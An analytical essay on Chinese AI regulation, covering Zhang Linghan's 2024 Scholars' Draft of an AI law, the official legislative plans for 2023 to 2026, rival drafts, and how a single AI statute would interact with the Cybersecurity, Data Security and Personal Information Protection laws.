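# Zhang Linghan on whether China needs a comprehensive AI law

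## China's AI rules and the official plans for an AI law, 2023 to 2026

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on data and AI. She is a professor at the Institute of Data Law and Governance of the China University of Political Science and Law and a director of the China Law Society's branch for internet and information law, according to Tsinghua University's conference profile *ZHANG Linghan*. She also sat on the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel that reported to the Secretary-General. She was the lead author of the Scholars' Draft, a complete draft of a Chinese AI law that a group from seven law schools published in March 2024.

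That draft proposed a comprehensive AI law, meaning a single statute that the national legislature passes and that applies across sectors. China has no such law, but it has a growing set of narrower AI rules. The government has announced work on AI legislation every year since 2023, and the wording of these announcements has changed twice.

### Laws, regulations and rules

National legislation in China has three main ranks. Laws rank highest, below only the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC) passes a few of them at its annual session, and the NPC Standing Committee passes most of the rest. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations, which rank second. Ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China issue departmental rules, which rank third.

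A rule's legal rank affects the penalties it can create. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry with no higher-ranking law or regulation to rely on can create only warnings, public criticism and small fines. In 2021 the State Council capped those fines at 100,000 yuan in ordinary cases. By contrast, fines under the Personal Information Protection Law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's turnover. The agencies behind the 2023 rules on generative AI avoided the limit on ministry penalties by referring to the penalties in existing statutes. Where no statute has a matching penalty, the regulator can warn or criticise a company and order it to correct or suspend its service, but cannot fine it.

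Departmental rules are also limited in scope. The Legislation Law bars ministries from adding to the duties of citizens and companies without a basis in a law or a State Council decision, and it reserves the basic institutions of civil law for the legislature. A ministry could therefore hardly create a new liability regime for harm caused by an AI system. Judges decide administrative cases on the basis of laws and regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, so they can decline to apply a rule that conflicts with a higher-ranking law or regulation.

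Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment should eventually move from departmental rules to rules of higher legal rank. He argued in the interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, that this would give them more authority and make enforcement more effective.

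### The AI rules in force

Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, go through the AI rules one by one. Five of them govern services that reach the public:

- **Recommendation algorithms** (in force March 2022): providers must let users switch off personalisation, and may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices.
- **Deep synthesis** (issued 2022, in force January 2023): providers must visibly mark face swaps, cloned voices and similar content as AI-generated, and must obtain separate consent before a user edits someone's face or voice.
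- **Generative AI** (in force August 2023): providers must keep a record of where their training data came from, and must remove illegal content and retrain the model to prevent it.
- **Labelling** (in force September 2025): providers must put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and distribution platforms must check that apps have the labelling function.
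- **Anthropomorphic services** (in force July 2026): providers of AI companions must remind users that they are talking to a machine, verify ages, refuse virtual intimate relationships to minors and step in when a user threatens self-harm.

The earlier rules repeatedly require a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm or model with the regulator. This duty depends on influence over the public, so much AI falls outside it. The generative AI rules do not apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only internally. The rules on anthropomorphic services exclude ordinary customer-service bots and work assistants. They require an assessment in several cases, including when a service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

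Trial measures on ethics review, in force since March 2026, also cover research. Universities, hospitals and companies that do AI work must set up ethics committees, and outside experts must re-examine three kinds of project: human-machine systems with a strong effect on emotions or health, models able to steer public consciousness, and highly autonomous decision systems in safety-sensitive settings. In April 2026 the authorities released draft rules on digital humans, such as virtual presenters, for comment.

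The policy term for this approach is "small, fast and targeted" (小快灵) rules, which are short instruments that each address one problem. They rest on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. None of the three is an AI law, although the legislature added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Xie and colleagues think the system has "basically taken shape". That is fair from a compliance lawyer's point of view, since a company can find out what it has to do. The scholars disagree about whether these rules and statutes are enough.

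### What the yearly plans contain

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative work plan listing the bills they intend to work on. The plans sort bills into tiers, but including a bill is not a commitment to pass it.

The NPC Standing Committee divides its legislative projects into bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and preparatory projects. It listed AI among the preparatory projects in three annual legislative plans, *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024), *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) and *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026). In *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, South China Morning Post reporter Phoebe Zhang also counted 2026 as the third listing in a row.

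The State Council's annual legislative plans separate bills it means to submit to the legislature from bills it is only "preparing to submit" (预备提请). The annex to the 2023 plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists the draft AI Law as "preparing to submit", and the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) reported that the 2024 plan did the same. The 2025 plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), omits it.

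| Year | State Council plan | NPC Standing Committee plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The State Council is "preparing to submit" a draft AI Law | No AI project, by Phoebe Zhang's count |
| 2024 | Draft AI Law again a preparatory project, as Geopolitechs reported | The NPC Standing Committee lists projects on "the healthy development of AI" as preparatory: research and drafting to go on, review "as circumstances allow" |
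| 2025 | The State Council will "advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI" | The NPC Standing Committee keeps the same wording on AI |
| 2026 | "Improve AI governance and accelerate comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development", as quoted in Legal Daily | The NPC Standing Committee keeps the same wording on AI |

The wording in the right-hand column hardly changes. Between 2024 and 2026, the legislature changed the item listed next to AI from "network governance" to "illegal conduct online" and then to "online violence", but kept the AI phrase the same. It scheduled 39, 37 and 34 bills for review in those three years, and none was an AI law.

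### What "preparing to submit" commits the government to

The draft AI Law's place in the 2023 annex seems to have committed the State Council to very little. The annex first lists 17 bills that the State Council meant to submit and names the body responsible for drafting each, such as the Ministry of Education for the law on preschool education. One long sentence then lists 34 more bills that the State Council was preparing to submit, with no drafter or date for any of them. The draft AI Law is the 25th of these, between a broadcasting law and a law on pharmacists.

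The other bills named in the sentence progressed at different speeds. The legislature scheduled its first review of the National Development Planning Law for 2025 and had passed the law by the spring of 2026. Amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law moved faster and were scheduled for a first review in 2024. But three years on, the telecommunications law, the consumption tax law and the pharmacists law were still preparatory projects in the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan. The phrase therefore indicates that the government had a particular bill in mind, but such a bill could become law within three years or not at all.

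Some press reports overstated it. In June 2023, the Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the draft would go to the NPC Standing Committee that year, but it did not. The legislature's staff were at least thinking about the subject. According to Geopolitechs, Wang Hongyu, then head of the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a keynote speech on AI legislation at a conference in Beijing in July 2024.

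In 2025 the State Council named 16 bills to submit and 25 it was preparing to submit, and the AI Law was no longer among them. The only remaining reference to AI legislation was a sentence about advancing legislative work, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, and it named no bill or drafter. AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, called this an apparent step back from the 2023 and 2024 language, though perhaps a more nuanced shift than it looked. Zhang denied that it was a retreat.

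### Was the 2026 plan the first confirmation?

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both published their plans on 11 May 2026. Phoebe Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that China had "confirmed for the first time" that it was drawing up a comprehensive law on AI.

That is wrong if it means a national AI statute. The State Council had put a draft AI Law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, and the same newspaper had covered the 2023 plan in Feng (2023), *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*. The law firm Akin Gump had used the same adjective in its notice on the Scholars' Draft, *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), which described the item in the 2023 plan as "a comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Law".

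The word "comprehensive" (综合性) and the promise to accelerate legislation were both new in the AI wording of these plans. The 2026 text is also much more detailed. A second clause calls for faster legislation on important uses of AI and on what the State Council regards as its common elements (data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security).

The new wording is less definite than the old in one respect, however. The State Council named a bill, the draft AI Law, in 2023, but in 2026 it referred only to "comprehensive legislation", which most naturally means one broad statute but does not give it a title. The second clause also suggests that the government expects separate legislation on data, algorithms and the other subjects to continue alongside any comprehensive law.

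### The position at the end of 2026

Officials returned to the subject several times during the year. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that Justice Minister He Rong promised in March to accelerate research on AI legislation. Her ministry coordinates the government's legislative work and drafts many bills itself. Ji's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) reports that on 27 May, two weeks after the plan came out, Vice Minister Wu Zeng spoke of speeding up work to "research and advance" comprehensive legislation. Both officials used the word "research", which was not in the plan.

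The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, has sounded more eager. After its press conference on 31 July, the technology site ITHome ran the headline that the agency would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law", restoring the old title (*国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). The article gives little support for its headline. It reports remarks by the agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, on risk monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human direction, but nothing about a bill or a timetable. The agency held another press conference on 3 November, and Caixin's headline the next day was that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Caixin added that the country still had no national statute dedicated to AI.

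The Justice Ministry remarks that circulated in the same week carry less weight. Yang Xiangbin, who heads the ministry's bureau for public legal services, recommended at a conference on international commercial law that China advance AI-related legislation, according to Chen (2026), in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*. His speech was mostly about trade rules and cross-border legal services, and he did not report any progress on a draft.

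The NPC Standing Committee closed its next session on 6 November after adopting laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, along with a revised Water Law. The only AI item that Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists among the results was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which puts no duties on Chinese developers. The Antarctic law was a preparatory project in the Standing Committee's 2025 plan, in the same paragraph as AI, and it passed about eighteen months later. A preparatory project can therefore become law quickly once a text exists and the leadership wants it.

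By early December 2026, no official draft of an AI law had been published, and scholars had written the complete drafts open to discussion.

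## The 2024 draft law and the argument for a single statute

After the State Council listed a draft AI Law in its 2023 plan, two groups of scholars wrote their own full drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the group that wrote the Model Law, which first appeared in August 2023. Zhang's group released the Scholars' Draft in March 2024.

Zhang gave her reasons in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), a 2024 article in the law journal 法律科学. She restated them in a short essay for a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Beihang University's journal published that May.

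### Zhang's premises

Zhang starts by claiming that states compete over AI rules as well as over the technology. By the spring of 2024, the European Union had passed its AI Act, the US president had signed an executive order on AI (since revoked), and the UN General Assembly had adopted an AI resolution without a vote. Zhang treats this as a contest in "legal soft power" (法治软实力). She writes that international governance needs more Chinese participation and that China should therefore build its AI legislation more systematically.

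Zhang also argues that nobody can predict how the AI industry will develop, so regulators need a system they can revise as they go.

She calls China a "leading catch-up" country (领先的追赶者) in the AI race, with the United States as the front-runner. She writes that for such a country "not developing is the greatest insecurity". She cites a People's Daily report on Premier Li Qiang's talks with German business leaders in June 2023 in a footnote to that line.

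She therefore concludes that the statute should aim to promote development. She wants lawmakers to write it in the general-provisions style (总则式), setting principles and a framework and leaving the detail to later rules, and to complete the system in stages. She also wants the law to put people first, and in the symposium she insists that individual rights must not be sacrificed for innovation.

Uncertainty is a good reason to keep a law minimal and easy to amend, and catching up is a reason to keep duties light. But neither favours one statute over several, and uncertainty could just as well be a reason not to legislate yet. International competition over AI rules favours a single text, since one law is easier to present abroad than a dozen ministry rules, but that is a weak reason for choosing a domestic legal structure. The case for a comprehensive AI law therefore depends mainly on what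 is wrong with the existing rules.

Zhang's co-drafters did not all share her emphasis on development. Yang Jianjun, whose essay opens the symposium, called safety the precondition for AI's long-term development. He wanted the law to prevent the social scoring of individuals and emotion detection at work and in schools. The draft is closer to Zhang's view. It has no list of forbidden uses, and it allows AI in social credit scoring as long as this does not infringe people's equal access to public services.

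### From the argument to the articles

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned this programme into 96 articles in nine chapters. Six of the seven named drafters are legal scholars. The other, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

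**Promotion.** The chapter on development (Articles 14 to 31) comes before any duty on companies. It covers the three inputs that Zhang regards as essential to AI:

- **Computing power:** the state plans and allocates computing resources and builds public platforms that small firms can use. If an operator of computing infrastructure can no longer run it, the authorities may appoint another to take over.
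- **Algorithms:** industry bodies draw up a catalogue of recommended models, and the state supports work on foundation models, the large general models that others adapt.
- **Data:** provincial governments build pools of public data for AI.

The draft adds tax credits, research funding and priority in government procurement. Co-drafter Zhao Jingwu also pointed to its incentives for AI insurance when he spoke to the Global Times at its launch.

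Although the law's first aim is to promote development, the chapter contains few firm commitments. Seventeen of its eighteen articles begin with "The State", usually followed by a verb such as "supports", "encourages" or "promotes", and they set no sums or deadlines. The exception is Article 24, which developers could rely on in court because it lets them train models on copyrighted work under certain conditions.

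**Users' rights.** Articles 32 to 40 are firmer. Providers must tell users what a system does, where it fails and what risks it carries. People whose interests an AI system may significantly affect can demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have a human take part in a new one. Employers may not dismiss or punish workers on the basis of AI alone. If a provider refuses a request under these articles, the person can sue.

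**Critical AI.** The heaviest duties fall on critical AI, which Article 50 defines as:

- AI in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on a person's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use.

Other laws and regulations may add further kinds of critical AI. The authorities decide which systems are critical, and a provider then has seven working days to register. Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security management unit, publish the contact details of the person responsible, assess the system at least once a year and keep an emergency plan. They must also disclose risks to users and give them a workable way to supervise the system. Another article requires developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment and other technical means" to make it safe, and to report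 their safety assessments.

Zhang argues that this category frees ordinary developers from most of the burden. It does free them from the special duties, but the general ones are not trivial. Article 42 would require every developer and provider, even a company selling a chess program, to assess a product for bias and security risks before offering it and to keep the report for three years. In the same symposium, Cheng Ying argued that small firms should have simpler filing because large companies can turn equal treatment to their own advantage. The draft helps small firms obtain computing power and data but does not lighten their duties.

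Zhang uses Articles 61 and 62 to deal with uncertainty. Under these articles, the authorities grade AI by its economic importance and the harm it could do, and they change the standards as technology and uses change. She presents this as a safeguard against one-size-fits-all regulation.

The draft does not apply to private or family use, scientific research, or free and open-source AI, and it leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. Han Xuzhi, another co-drafter, explained that without the research exemption, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality requirements. He thinks research should lose the exemption once it becomes a product for others to use. Article 93 allows the authorities to reduce or waive administrative and criminal penalties for firms with a working compliance system that cooperate with an investigation or, in criminal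 cases, admit guilt. It does not reduce the compensation a firm owes to people it has harmed.

### The open-source exemption and its narrowing

The open-source exemption may be the most consequential in the draft, since many of China's best-known models are open. Han's reason was that people who give a model away cannot effectively control how others use it. Article 90 applies the same idea to liability. A foundation model provider shares liability if it knew, or should have known, that others were using the model illegally and failed to act, but the rule does not cover open-source models.

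The draft does not define "open source", yet Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the law. Even a model powerful enough to count as critical AI would be exempt if its developer released it as free and open source.

Zhang revised this position in an essay with He Jiaxin in May 2025. As AI Safety in China summarised it, they still thought an exemption justified, because open models widen access, allow outsiders to check them and reduce dependence on foreign technology. But they warned that people can strip out a model's safeguards, and they proposed strict conditions:

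- The release must be non-profit, and any monetisation may disqualify the model.
- Publishing the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, is not enough.
- The model must contain no backdoors or deceptive behaviour.
- The developer must disclose data sources, publish a risk assessment, guard against misuse and fix reported vulnerabilities.

A developer that meets these conditions could be excused from certain duties, such as registering its algorithm. This exemption is much narrower than Article 95. Alibaba, for instance, publishes its Qwen models but also sells access to them through its cloud business, so it might not qualify. The newsletter questioned whether some of the conditions were practical, since a developer may be unable to monitor or patch a model that others have downloaded.

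### A hospital triage tool

Suppose a company takes a free open-source language model, trains it further on emergency-room records and sells the result to a hospital. Nurses enter a patient's symptoms, and the tool recommends how urgently the patient should see a doctor.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the group that released the original model has no obligations. The company is both the developer and the provider of the adapted tool, and it cannot claim the exemption because it sells the tool. Before the sale, it must assess the tool for bias and security risks and explain the tool's limits to the hospital. The tool also looks like critical AI, because a wrong answer can be fatal. If the authorities agree, the company must register it, assess it every year and meet the other special duties.

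The hospital is the user. Article 72 requires it to hold the proper medical licences and to treat the tool's output only as a reference, so a nurse or doctor must make the decision. The patient can ask the company for an explanation and can reject a ranking that no human has reviewed.

If the tool ranks a heart attack as minor and the patient dies, the burden of proof depends on whether the tool is critical AI. If it is, the company is liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. For ordinary AI, the family would have to show that the company had failed in one of its duties under the law. The hospital is liable if it was itself at fault, for example because a nurse followed the tool without looking at the patient. Serious violations of the draft also carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

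Departmental rules alone require less, and what they require depends largely on who enters the symptoms. The generative AI rules govern services to the public, so they apply if the hospital puts the tool in an app for patients, but probably not if only nurses use it. The law firm Haldanes (2024) describes two separate filing duties under the existing rules, one for certain algorithms and one for generative AI models, but a triage app might have too little influence on the public to trigger either.

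If the company did have to file, it would in practice have to meet national standards that are officially voluntary. These standards, in effect since November 2025, require tests for 31 risks in five categories, according to AI Safety in China. The categories range from violations of socialist values to commercial misconduct. The category for risks in particular fields comes closest to covering a wrong triage decision.

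Under the 2026 ethics measures, the company and the hospital would each need an ethics committee, and outside experts would probably have to re-examine a tool with such a strong effect on health. Medical-device law may also require approval of the software. The AI rules don't specify who compensates the family, which would have to rely on the Civil Code's general provisions on medical and product liability. The draft would add a reversed burden of proof, much larger fines, and safety duties that apply whether or not a tool can sway the public.

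The Model Law would regulate the same tool through a permit. Under the 2023 version, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the regulator keeps a "negative list" of risky products and services. If triage tools were on it, the company would need a permit before starting research and development. It would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and the regulator would normally have 45 days to decide on a complete application. Products not on the list only had to be filed, and the 2024 version dropped the filing requirement for services with few users. AI Safety in China reported that the 2025 version kept licensing for high-risk uses. Zhang's draft requires no such permit for critical AI, although Article 49 leaves in place any licence that other laws require. *Artificial Intelligence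 "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. Zhou Hui defends the list as more predictable, because unclear risk grades make it hard for companies to plan. However, the regulator writes the list and updates it periodically, which reduces that advantage.

### Would one statute repair the existing rules?

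Zhou Hui makes the strongest argument for a statute in the symposium, which is that the existing AI rules have low legal rank. The triage case supports his argument, because no ministry could reverse the burden of proof or create a fine of 50 million yuan on its own authority.

The low rank of AI rules is a reason to pass laws, but the legislature could pass several instead of one comprehensive AI law. It raised the rank of AI rules without a comprehensive law when it added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. Wang and colleagues also point to bills on finance, road traffic, the environment and academic degrees that raised AI questions, and to State Council regulations on network data and the protection of minors online that cover parts of the field.

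Fragmentation is the better argument for a single law. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, writes that China's scattered AI provisions leave gaps in some areas and overlap in others. She concedes that legislating field by field is quick, but says it produces conflicting definitions and inconsistent duties. A single law would clarify companies' legal position and give regulators a common standard, which would make selective enforcement harder.

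She gives few examples. For the overlaps and conflicting definitions, she cites Deng Jianpeng and Ma Wenjie's *人工智能"逐案设法"治理模式的优化* (2024), but they draw a different conclusion from these problems. They would improve case-by-case rule-making with industry standards, company commitments and regular reviews of the rules, and they warn against expecting law to solve everything. Cheng Ying gives a more concrete example. She says companies widely report that they cannot tell how the assessment of large models relates to ethics review, and that the two partly duplicate each other. A company with a public triage app could well face both.

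Zhang's draft would probably not end this duplication. Article 59 leaves each ministry in charge of AI in its own field, and Article 60 has each write its own detailed rules. A national coordination mechanism sits above the ministries, but they keep their powers. Zhou Hui wants one lead authority to stop several regulators from policing the same conduct, and the 2023 Model Law gives that role to a National AI Office. The argument from fragmentation therefore supports Zhou's design more than Zhang's.

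### What a single statute would leave open

Zheng Zhifeng, one of Zhang's co-drafters, argued in the symposium that nobody should expect one AI law to solve every problem the industry meets. Even the Civil Code, which covers a far more mature field, leaves many questions open. An AI law also covers both public and private law, and scholars do not yet agree on its basic concepts. The main problem also differs by sector. It is liability for accidents with driverless cars, data handling with face recognition, and copyright with generative AI. Zheng wants the AI law to state general rules and defer to other laws wherever they provide otherwise.

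The draft's chapter on special uses shows how little a general law can settle. It covers nine areas in nine articles, and medical AI gets a single sentence. That sentence keeps a human in charge of triage but doesn't divide liability between the hospital and the company when a nurse reasonably trusts a bad recommendation. Cheng Ying thought that liability for medical AI belonged in separate legislation for the sector. So at least two of the drafters thought other laws would have to supply the details missing from their text. This is compatible with Zhang's plan to complete the system in stages, but it means that many of the rules would still have to be written after the law passed.

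Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024), in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开*, instead propose a basic AI law with separate statutes on industrial promotion and technical standards. The draft's promotion chapter contains few enforceable rules, so a basic law could omit it without much harm. Zhou Hanhua (2024), in *论我国人工智能立法的定位*, is warier of any one-size-fits-all law because a mistake in it would be hard to reverse. Adjustable grading partly addresses that worry, since ministries could change the grades without amending the statute.

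That flexibility leaves the draft vague about who counts as a provider of critical AI, though it is exact about what happens to one, down to the seven working days for registration. The drafters do not say how much computing power amounts to "a certain level", and they leave the grading standards to the ministries. Officials would therefore decide who bears the heaviest duties, probably through the same low-ranking instruments that Zhou Hui finds inadequate, but backed by a statute's fines and liability rules. Until those standards appeared, the company with the triage tool would not know whether it would have to prove in court that it was not at fault.

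## How an AI law should fit with the data and cybersecurity laws

Drafters of a comprehensive AI law in China have to decide how it should fit with three statutes that already bind AI companies. The Cybersecurity Law governs the networks a company runs, the Data Security Law governs the data it holds, and the Personal Information Protection Law governs what it does with information about identifiable people. All three apply whether or not the company uses AI. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin, 2026) describes a Beijing company whose app offered AI avatars and, in the background, uploaded records of which other apps its users installed and removed. Regulators were able to warn and fine the company under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law without an AI rule.

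A new law could repeat these duties, override them or deal with what they leave out. Repetition mostly produces extra paperwork. Overriding them could be difficult. The NPC Standing Committee passed all three statutes, so an AI law that it passed would have the same rank. Between laws of equal rank, the Legislation Law gives specific provisions priority over general ones, and newer provisions priority over older ones. But it may be unclear which law is more specific, because an AI law would be more specific about the technology and the Personal Information Protection Law is more specific about the data. If a new general provision conflicts with an old specific one and it is unclear which applies, the NPC Standing Committee has to decide.

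### Zhang's answer and the group's text

Zhang answers briefly in the abstract of her 2024 article, writing that AI legislation should distil lessons from earlier internet legislation (提炼既往网络立法经验) and borrow from foreign law and international rules where reasonable. The general-provisions style follows from this, since a short framework law is less likely to conflict with detailed statutes. In the 2024 symposium, she concentrates on what an AI law should add, such as special duties for critical AI. She names none of the three statutes there and does not discuss what should happen when they conflict with an AI law.

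She returned to the subject in 2025 in an article in *Science* with Zhou Hui and others, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China, they argued for harmonising and simplifying the existing rules, "potentially" through a consolidated AI law. That is a cautious position, given that Zhang and Zhou led the two rival drafts of such a law.

Seven people wrote the Scholars' Draft, so its articles do not necessarily reflect Zhang's personal views, but it shows what "distilling" can mean in practice. Zhang and her colleagues never name the three statutes and usually write "in accordance with law" instead. But they took many of the draft's mechanisms from those statutes, sometimes almost word for word, and applied them more widely.

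| Scholars' Draft | Model in existing law | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Grading of AI by economic importance and possible harm (Article 61) | Grading of data in the Data Security Law | Covers AI systems |
| Security unit, responsible person and yearly assessment for critical AI (Articles 52 and 54) | Duties of critical infrastructure operators in the Cybersecurity Law | Covers developers and providers of AI |
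| Risk assessment, with records kept for three years (Article 42) | Impact assessment in the Personal Information Protection Law | Covers every AI product, even one that uses no personal information |
| Right to an explanation and to refuse a purely automated decision (Article 35) | The same two rights in the Personal Information Protection Law | Adds a new decision with human involvement, and protects organisations too |
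| Company must prove it was not at fault (Article 85) | The same rule for harm from handling personal information | Covers any harm from critical AI |
| Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover (Article 82) | The same maximum in the Personal Information Protection Law | Covers serious violations of any duty in the draft |
| Limits on keeping and sharing what users type (Article 34) | The 2023 generative AI rules | Covers all AI, with the rank of a law |

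Copying mechanisms from existing laws is a sensible way to write a new law quickly, and companies would recognise the procedures. But the drafters did not connect the copied mechanisms to the originals.

The overlap is clearest for critical AI. Critical information infrastructure is the Cybersecurity Law's term for systems, such as those in energy, transport and finance, whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the public. The draft classifies AI "applied to" such infrastructure as critical AI. A grid operator, for example, must already assess its network every year under the Cybersecurity Law. If it built its own model to forecast demand, the draft would also require it to assess the model every year and report the result to an AI regulator, and no article allows it to combine the two assessments.

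The liability rules could conflict. Suppose a chatbot that is not critical AI leaks a user's address. The Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to prove that it was not at fault, but under the draft the user would normally have to show that the company had failed in a duty. The drafters surely did not mean to weaken privacy law, and a court could avoid that result by applying the older rule. One sentence preserving the older statute would have settled the matter. Zheng Zhifeng pointed out in the symposium that the EU's AI Act has such a provision, which leaves the EU's data protection law intact.

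### A model trained on scraped text

Suppose a company collects ten million web pages to train a chatbot. The pages include newspaper articles, novels and forum posts in which people give their names and describe their illnesses.

When the company collects web pages, the Data Security Law requires it to use lawful and proper means. The State Council's regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, add that anyone using automated tools must assess the effect on the websites and must not break into or disrupt them. Wang and colleagues describe these regulations as a broad framework for AI governance, although the regulations are not mainly about AI. Since October 2025, the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has also barred companies from bypassing technical barriers to take data that another business lawfully holds.

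**Personal information.** The Personal Information Protection Law has no general "legitimate interests" ground, which companies in Europe can invoke for training. The company therefore needs consent or one of the law's specific grounds. The most useful ground covers information that is already lawfully public, which the company may process within a "reasonable scope" unless the person has refused. It still needs consent if the processing would have a major effect on the person. It is unclear under the law whether training a commercial chatbot falls within a reasonable scope. The posts about illness are riskier because health information is "sensitive", so the company must show a specific purpose and sufficient need and carry out an impact assessment. If automated collection unavoidably picks up personal information that the company does not need or lacks the required consent for, the network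 data regulations require the company to delete or anonymise it. The cautious course is to filter out names and medical details before training.

The Copyright Law lists the uses that need neither permission nor payment, such as private study and quotation, and commercial model training is not on the list. The company needs licences for the novels and articles, or it has to persuade a court that training on them without licences is lawful.

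The 2023 generative AI rules gather most of this into one article. Training data must come from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property, and using personal information requires consent or another legal basis. The rules exempt research and services not offered to the public. Officials added this exemption after consulting on a first version, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The exemption does not apply to the statutes, so a company training a model only for its own staff still needs a lawful basis for using the forum posts.

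The Scholars' Draft would change little about how the law treats personal information. Article 34 requires developers to handle requests to see, correct or delete personal information, but it doesn't add a legal ground for training on it, define reasonable use, or explain how to delete a person's information from a model already trained on their posts. Under existing law, a company that cannot technically delete information must stop processing it, except to store and protect it, which on a strict reading could mean withdrawing the chatbot.

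For the novels and articles, the draft would change a great deal. Under Article 24, the company could use them without permission or payment if three conditions hold:

- the use has a different purpose or function from the original;
- it does not affect the normal use of the work;
- it does not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests.

The company would also have to mark the source "in a conspicuous manner". For ten million pages, a published list of websites might be enough, or the requirement might be impossible to meet. The drafters do not say which. The third condition would cause the most litigation. A novelist could argue that a chatbot able to write similar novels harms her market, and Article 24 does not settle whether that harm is unreasonable. The exception covers only training. If users got the chatbot to reproduce her chapters, she could notify the provider under Article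 87 and ask it to block the prompts.

In the symposium, Cheng Ying gives the economic reason for such an exception. Research among companies found that Chinese models train mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and that Chinese datasets draw largely on local government portals and major news sites. Copyright keeps better material, including the academic database CNKI, out of the Chinese datasets. Her suggested wording is close to Article 24, but it protects the author's right to be named, whereas the draft requires the source to be marked. Zhang does not mention copyright in her symposium essay, so the exception is better attributed to the group than to her.

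Ministries cannot create a copyright exception on their own, because the Copyright Law allows exceptions beyond those it lists only if a law or State Council regulation provides for them. But the State Council could add one by regulation, or the legislature could amend the Copyright Law, without a comprehensive AI law.

Article 95 excludes research and free, open-source AI from the law, including Article 24. If Article 95 is read literally, a company selling a closed chatbot could use Article 24's exception to train on novels for free, but a university laboratory or a developer giving its model away could not. This is the reverse of what the drafters wanted for open source, and they could fix it by having Article 95 exempt these groups only from the law's duties.

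### Consistency or exceptions

The symposium contributors agreed that an AI law had to fit with the older laws, but they meant different things by this. Yang Jianjun wanted the AI law to be consistent overall with the three statutes and with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Consistency with the statutes protects existing rights, but it is harder to justify for the 2022 rules, because they are departmental rules, which a law outranks, and one purpose of an AI law would be to correct such rules.

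Cheng Ying was more willing to change the older laws. She wanted to relax the copyright limits and the requirement that companies use data only for its original purpose. To address companies' complaints about duplicate reviews, she called for the AI law to create a single assessment system and say which regulator runs it. The draft does not do this. Its risk assessment includes a check on whether the company has carried out an ethics review, which links the two procedures but leaves both in place. In the training example, the company would have to write an impact assessment for the health information and a separate, overlapping risk assessment for the chatbot.

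Zhou Hui went further on personal information. He proposed reducing developers' duties to protect it while they build foundation models, and introducing statutory licences, which let a developer use a work without permission but require the developer to pay for it. His proposals would settle the question that Article 34 leaves open. They would also weaken a right that people already have, and a legislature should debate that openly. Zhang's draft is safer for the people in the forum posts but leaves the developer as uncertain as before.

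Two of Zhang's co-drafters disagreed less than it may seem about whether an AI law should have separate rules for data, algorithms and computing power. One of them, Han Xuzhi, opposed this division because it would defeat the law's purpose and blur the line between AI law and internet law. He wanted the law to regulate the development, provision and use of AI products and services. He also pointed out that the Cyberspace Administration can regulate only online services, so its rules do not cover products such as surgical robots and self-driving cars.

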